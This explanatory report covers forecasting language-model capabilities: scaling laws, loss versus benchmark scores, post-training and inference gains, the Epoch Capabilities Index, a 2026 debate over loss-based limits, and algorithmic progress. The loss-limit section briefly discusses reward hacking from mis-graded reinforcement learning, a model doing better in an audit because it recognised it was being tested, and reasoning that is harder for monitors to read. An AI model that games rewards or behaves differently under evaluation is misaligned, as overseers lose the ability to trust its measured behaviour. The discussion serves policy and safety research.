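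Even when models share the same curve relating loss to performance, that curve may not be smooth. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. All of them stayed close to chance on these four tests, so their results alone would have shown no trend to extrapolate.

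Du and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the threshold. They rescored the two exams using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and again using the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Both measures showed the same turn at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but it can improve without any learning. On a question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer scores 1.5 on average if it puts all its confidence in one option at random, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25 per cent.

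The threshold of 2.2 applies only to that text and tokenizer, so regulators can't use it as a general threshold for danger. The broader claim, that models with equal loss have equal ability, holds only for models trained on the same data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call this claim the perplexity-capability correspondence and cite 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that it holds across different model sizes, settings, architectures and even tokenizers.

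*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, the two groups had equal scores at equal loss when loss was measured on C4's web text. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, which group scored higher at a given loss depended on which of the two texts was used to measure it.

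Testing two companies' models on the same passages doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the choice of passages can decide which model looks more capable. The correspondence also applies only to pretrained models, because post-training changes what a model can do without changing its recorded pretraining loss.

### Forecasts of task scores

The best-known forecast of an ability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Both predictions were close. OpenAI said that knowing a model's capabilities before training could improve decisions about safety, according to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale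 Remained Elusive?*

For the programming problems, OpenAI fitted a power law to the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. On a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as one from 10 to 100 per cent, which makes the early progress of small models visible. The small models must still succeed occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI showed that a developer could forecast success on problems its small models sometimes solved, but gave no method for problems they never solved, which matter most if the worry is an entirely new ability.

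*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar formula on Pythia, a family of eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. On the easier benchmark, GSM8K, the researchers tried to predict the score of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less, adding larger models to the fit until the prediction stabilized. To predict success within one attempt or within 100, they needed models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. To predict success within 10,000 attempts, they needed about a thirtieth.

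Even then, the error was about 10 per cent of the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 10 per cent, the forecast would be around 8 or 13 per cent, which is accurate enough for most planning. But the target model took only 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, over 1,700 times less than Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated further, but one published success is not enough to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

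The study also bears on what developers should disclose. When the researchers replaced training compute with separate figures for parameters and tokens, the formula fitted the existing models more closely but predicted the largest one about as well as before. They also tried using the probability a model gives to a correct written solution. With this third predictor, the fitted constants hardly changed even when the researchers used models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the final predictions were about as good as with the other two.

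Most tasks may not follow such tidy curves. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, the score rose in a straight line with a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The 39 per cent figure is not the share of abilities that can be forecast. The analysis counts a task with a sudden leap as a failure, although an S-shaped curve might fit it well. According to Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, none of the 46 tasks required a model to write out an answer, so the figure is weak evidence about programming or other extended work. The result also depends on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study. Scores on a test of everyday knowledge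 rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. A reading test showed a trend in the first study but none in the second, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look more regular over a wider range of models, but a forecaster would have to establish that for each task, and for a new ability there would be no earlier results to check.

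### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers, which pretraining loss does not measure. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.08. Its probability for the correct answer is three times as high, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

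Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this effect through five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with training compute, first using the raw probability of the correct answer and then at each step of the conversion into a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation using raw probabilities was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When the researchers considered only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, that share fell to 40 per cent. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

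Using the Brier score didn't restore the lost predictability, although the 2023 paper had used it to make jumps disappear. The score gives partial credit, but it still depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, so its curve can be smooth and still hard to predict. Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the same shift of probability between wrong options may change the answer on one question but not on another. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option for every question. They found some regularity in those probabilities, but also a spread of several orders of magnitude, and left open whether such forecasts are possible.

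Meta partly avoided this problem by forecasting Llama 3's science score in two stages. It first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into a score with a curve fitted partly to the Llama 2 models, which could already answer many of the questions.

### Borrowing evidence from other models

Training a family of small models costs money and requires the developer's data. Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed observational scaling laws, which use existing public models. Because these models differ in many ways besides size, the researchers infer a few underlying capability scores from the models' results on several benchmarks, and use those scores instead of size to predict performance on other tasks. This approach uses far more models than any one researcher could train. Forecasting a planned model's performance still requires an estimate of how efficiently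 its developer turns compute into capability, and that estimate will be weakest for a new developer or a new training method.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how high a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can score after the best post-training. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested over 2,000 more. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98 per cent of models at each level of compute should score below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve was at 54 per cent for hard competition mathematics, 42 per cent for graduate-level science questions and 83 per cent for following instructions.

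An upper boundary is more useful to a regulator than an average, because the regulator wants to know what a skilled user might get a model to do. The boundary for post-trained models also rose fairly consistently with compute, whereas models that had only been pretrained often scored lower than others trained with less compute.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against models from the following three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, modestly better than the 3.6 points for a flat boundary that ignored compute. The test covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so it doesn't show that the boundary holds for models larger than any before.

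Mathematics was an exception, because the boundary kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that 13-billion-parameter models could attain at the beginning and end of their data, which ran from 2022 to 2026. On competition mathematics, the estimate rose from 3 to 94 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than competition mathematics does, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. A regulator who had used the early figures to conclude that 13-billion-parameter models were poor at mathematics would have been badly wrong within four years.

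Hu and colleagues used a small neural network instead of a fixed formula to forecast scores. They trained it on public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It predicted scores for the last four-fifths of a new run from the scores in the first fifth and the model's losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future losses.

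Those errors are less impressive than they look, because small models' scores vary little on many tests. On MMLU, guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the conventional curve and 2.0 for the neural network. Hu and colleagues also used both methods to predict which of two runs would end with the higher score on a task. The network was right 76.6 per cent of the time and the curve 63.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

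About 90 per cent of the network's advantage came from using a flexible method on the early scores, and only 10 per cent from the token losses. Adding the average loss gave no benefit. This result is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but it doesn't help predict the performance of an untrained model from its planned size and settings. The network also handles only classification tasks, so nobody has shown that it can forecast performance on long tasks.

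These methods are of little use for predicting an ability that no small model displays. Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict such abilities by fine-tuning small models on the task. Fine-tuning can make an ability appear in smaller models than would otherwise show it, and the researchers used the size of that shift to estimate at what scale the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability, but developers often increase compute by more than that between generations.

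An older example in Wei and colleagues' paper suggests how large the shift can be. GPT-3 needed 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning to write out the intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition in a model with 40 million parameters and 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP, about 3,500 times less. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models came from different families and the tasks were not identical. Still, a tester who had only prompted the small model would have greatly underestimated it. Fine-tuning also requires a clear idea of the ability and enough examples of it, and a developer may have neither for a hazard that nobody has anticipated.

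### Average scores and single abilities

Average scores across many benchmarks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite work by Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of varied tests, including some that were hard to predict separately. Part of the reason is that unrelated errors partly cancel out in an average. If scores on 46 tasks each miss their trend by about 10 points, and the misses are unrelated, the average will miss by only about 1.5 points. The gain is smaller if something, such as a change in training data, affects all the tasks at once.

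Compute seems to track this general level of ability better than it tracks a model's particular strengths. Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to three underlying factors, which together accounted for about 95 per cent of the differences between models. Only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute, so a compute figure gives little information about the other two.

An average score can also rise smoothly when each ability it covers appears suddenly. For example, a benchmark might have 50 tasks, each with a threshold size below which models always fail the task and above which they always complete it. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the range of model sizes, each new ability raises the average by 2 points, and the average climbs in an almost straight line. A forecaster could then predict the average accurately at every size without knowing which new task the next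 model would be able to do.

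## How post-training and inference compute change capability at a fixed size

Pretraining fixes a model's parameter count and pretraining loss, but the developer can keep making the model more capable for months afterwards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge. This division is a little too simple, because a model can also learn new things in post-training, but it helps explain why two models with the same size and loss can differ so much in what they can do.

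### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem several times and a program grades each attempt. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. For example, if the model gets 4 of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem right, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Each correct attempt is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. In a common version of the method, these differences determine how strongly each attempt changes the parameters. Over many thousands of problems, the model comes to rely on the methods that helped it succeed, such as splitting a problem into steps or checking a result.

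If all 16 attempts fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works best on tasks the pretrained model can already do occasionally, which is one reason pretraining still matters.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) isolates the effect of post-training unusually well. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to the pretrained version of V3, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, while the parameter count, pretraining token count and pretraining loss stayed the same. The run took about 101,000 processor-hours, under 4 per cent of V3's pretraining time.

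The formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out post-training compute if D counts only pretraining tokens. A fuller count can include it, but the result depends on which operations are counted. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N more, so a developer that counts only the parameter updates misses at least a quarter of the combined compute for both steps.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a scaling law for this stage in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 processor-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted the success rate R on held-out problems:

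R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, the model has made 91 per cent of its possible gain at ten times M and 99 per cent at a hundred times M, so more of the same training after that adds almost nothing.

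The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it predicted the second half closely. Some training choices changed the performance ceiling, while many others only changed how quickly the model approached it. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling and passed the small model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so size helps predict what reinforcement learning can achieve. But developers have to estimate the curve's constants from their own runs. The test problems also resembled the training problems, so the fit doesn't show how other abilities would change.

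### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The teacher's worked solutions give the student a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model a single score for a whole attempt. The student can also learn methods that it would rarely or never have found by trial and error.

DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One of these models, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME. The same pretrained model scored 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to it.

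Very little of this appears in the student's training compute. For example, fine-tuning a model on 10 billion tokens of worked solutions takes about 1/1,800 of the compute used to pretrain it on 18 trillion tokens. The teacher's training may have used far more compute than the student's, but it counts towards the student's figure only under a broad rule like the one Casper and colleagues favour. Developers can also put a teacher's text into the pretraining data. Those tokens count towards D, but D doesn't record that they came from a stronger model.

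### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. This lets it do calculations too long for a single forward pass.

For DeepSeek-V3, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP, or one part in 4.5 billion of its pretraining compute. A user could let the model reason for ten times as long without changing its pretraining loss or any figure the developer had reported. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that writing out reasoning steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, does not reduce a model's perplexity.

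Users can also put inference compute into repeated attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5 per cent, 50 attempts give a 92 per cent chance. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a DeepSeek coding model a set of real software faults to fix. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each, and produced at least one working fix for 56 per cent with 250 attempts each. Somebody still has to recognise the attempt that worked, which is easy when a program can test the result and much harder when the result is written advice.

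Extra inference compute can sometimes make up for a smaller model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger, keeping total compute equal. The small model did better on problems it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little, and pretraining a larger model was the better use of compute.

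### Tools and agent software

A language model by itself only produces text. Agent software runs any commands in that text, adds the results to the model's input and lets the model continue until the task is finished. This allows the model to run code, search for information, read error messages and fix its mistakes.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this software matters when the model stays the same. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 software faults. It fixed 2.7 per cent when a search program put relevant files into a single prompt, 11.0 per cent when it could use an ordinary command line, and 18.0 per cent when it had commands and a file viewer designed for language models. The researchers did not retrain the model, so its training compute stayed the same under any counting rule. Anyone who can send the model text can write such software.

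### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain on a programming test, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates candidates' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method works even when each model has results for only some of the benchmarks.

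The index treats the expected score of a model on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the gap between the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(K − D))).

K is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the results at once. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 130 should score 27 per cent, one at 150 should score 73 per cent, and one at 180 should score 98 per cent. Above that level, scores are too close to 100 per cent for the benchmark to distinguish models well. Harder benchmarks are used to compare those models, and results from models that have taken both old and new tests make it possible to place them all on the same scale.

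The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and there is no maximum. A 10-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

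Some developers train with particular benchmarks in mind, which inflates their models' scores on the index, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. A specialised model may also get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, so a low score does not rule out a particular hazardous skill.

Anthropic runs its own version. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because the two versions share so few benchmarks.

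### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's pretrained models over several years in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

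Anthropic responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, compared each company's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same scores for the older models, apart from rounding.

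| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measured loss on different data and in different units, so Claude's lower loss does not mean that it predicts text better. The scores are not directly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Comparisons between models from the same company are much more reliable.

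Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27.4 points. No single ratio of score gain to loss reduction fits both steps. A lower loss does not always come with a higher score either, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing against a limit based on loss, and it calculated the scores on mostly private tests. However, Epoch AI's public index supports the result, with scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, both close to Anthropic's figures.

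*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. That is very likely right, but the scores do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length and testers let them do so. The models could also have equal loss without sharing exactly the same pretrained parameters.

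Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measurements used only a small amount of unseen code and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the early part of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that recent models may do well on the test because OpenAI trained them on more code. These doubts do little to weaken the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which came after the tokenizer change and have almost identical losses.

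Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Capability had already been rising quickly for two years while loss hardly moved. When loss began to fall faster, growth in the ECI did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's account of their analysis.

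Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. The timing suggests that reasoning and reinforcement learning contributed to the faster growth, but developers also made many other changes over the same period.

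### Should loss be a common limit?

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He proposes basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements.

He argues that loss summarizes broad ability in one number and is not close to a ceiling, whereas benchmarks become outdated within months. He adds that it can be a warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is risky. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8.

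Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best internal model in November was at 0.732, so at the 2026 rate its models would enter that range in about two and a half months. Pachocki does not say in the warning which abilities will arrive. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

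Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and he considers it a better guide to capability than total training compute, partly because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. He objects that a high loss is poor evidence that a model is weak, although a low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable or that post-training will soon make it so. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

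Even the lower bound holds only as a tendency. Anthropic's unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a higher loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4. The bound also depends on competent post-training, since a pretrained model without any can do badly on tests it has the knowledge to pass.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining loss would make it a less reliable measure. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train partly on some other objective, to report a worse loss without harming the finished product. It would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model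 gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite even though it may be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but subtler versions would be harder to detect, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a new training objective counts as cheating.

A limit on loss might also give developers a reason to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, since they could no longer improve pretraining. Kaplan thinks that could be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and if one is graded incorrectly, intense training can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task. He also reports misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. The scores, where lower is better, fall from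 the smallest model to the largest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This evidence is thin, as Kaplan concedes. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour in the audit. Evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI, which has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, leaving human monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the monitoring models. The available evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

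The two positions are closer than they appear. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself named, including that loss misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after post-training. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple form of the limit, but they think post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

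In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's pretrained version on text published after all of them had been trained, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and used a linear regression to predict a model's ECI from this loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress happened without any improvement in loss. On these figures, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

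The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or miscellaneous data instead of code, which weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's curve. But 19 models is a small sample, and release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months. If developers increasingly trained with the benchmarks in mind, that would look like progress at fixed loss. Developers facing a limit would also put more effort into post-training than these developers did, which would raise the figure.

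The older closed models show faster gains. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), or about 24 points a year. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points in the eight months from version 3.5 to 3.7, or about 16 a year. Both periods include the arrival of reasoning models, a large step that a company can take only once. Every model in Ivanov's sample came after that step, so his figure is probably the better guide to steady progress from post-training, and the OpenAI figure the better guide to the gains possible when someone finds a new method.

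### Post-training gains as equivalent training compute

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure such gains on the same scale as gains from pretraining. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If ten times the training compute normally adds 10 points to a score, a technique that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5, and one that adds 13 points has a gain of about 20.

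A review of published work on tools, prompting, agent software, choosing the best of several answers, and training on generated data found that most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. When a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

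These estimates predate reasoning models and now look small. GPT-4.5 allows a rough update, because its 10-point lead over GPT-4o came mainly from pretraining a larger model. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much as GPT-4o, each further 10 points would require another tenfold increase, and the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would be equivalent to about 160 times the compute. If it took only five times as much, they would be equivalent to about 35 times. The range is wide because the calculation extrapolates from one uncertain comparison. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o also differed in their post-training. Still, both figures exceed the gap in training compute between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

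A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the test and the starting model. Access to a calculator may improve a model's long multiplication as much as an enormous amount of extra pretraining would, without improving its reading comprehension. Gains from different techniques also overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. For example, if a model has already learned to check its work, software that prompts it to check will add less.

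### When a pretraining disclosure goes out of date

Post-training can make a model's size, training tokens and pretraining loss a poor guide to its capability, even though these figures stay correct unless the developer resumes pretraining. This often happens before release, because that is when developers do most post-training.

After launch, each new round of reinforcement learning or distillation can move a model's capability further from the level that the disclosure suggested. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That December, a model with the same loss scored 15.5 points higher, and by the following April another with almost the same loss scored 6.5 points above that. Changes that involve no training can happen even faster. A developer can raise the limit on reasoning length in an afternoon, and an outside programmer can publish better agent software at any time.

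A developer can update the disclosure only for changes it knows about. It knows when it retrains a model or gives the model more time to reason, and it may notice new agent software if customers use the model through its own service. Once it has published the parameters, other people can fine-tune the model, distil a stronger one into it and run it for as long as they like on their own machines, and the developer may never find out.

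## How algorithmic progress changes what a given amount of compute buys

Developers improve their data and methods over time, so a new model trained with the same compute as an old one is usually more capable. They can also match the old model with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though better data may account for much of it. They measure it by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls.

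### Estimating the rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a performance level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Suppose the smallest training run to reach some score took 10^25 FLOP in one year and 2 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. The compute required would have fallen fivefold in two years, or about 2.2-fold a year.

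Few developers disclose their compute, so these trend lines are often fitted to a handful of models. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, compute efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

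Other researchers fit a single statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and a scaling law that allowed for steady improvement over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Updated data later widened the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The estimate also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any time, which Ho now calls clearly false. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

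Compute and methods improved together over those years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by comparing models that shared the same data and methods and differed only in scale. They used an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different numerical scale, and assumed that

K = s × ln(C) + b,

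where K is a model's capability, C is its training compute, s is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated s from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 to K. With s fixed, they calculated b for each model that advanced the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

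The result depends heavily on s. The yearly gain is fourfold using the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, fits a separate line at each of several capability levels to estimate how fast the compute requirement falls. A weighted average of the slopes is about sixtyfold a year, so the requirement halves every two months. The weights are subjective, and one level gave a slope of 30,000-fold a year. According to Ho, the median was sixteenfold and the author's overall guess was twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a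 year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He admits that this guess might change from one day to the next. The evidence rules out no progress fairly well, but it does not support a precise rate.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, which measures how much more efficient training methods are than those of a reference year. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

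If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. About five weeks later, it will take less than 10^25. A rule that applied only above 10^25 FLOP would cover the first model with that capability but could miss an equally capable model a little over two years later.

The timing varies greatly with the assumed rate:

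| Yearly gain | Close to the estimate of | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
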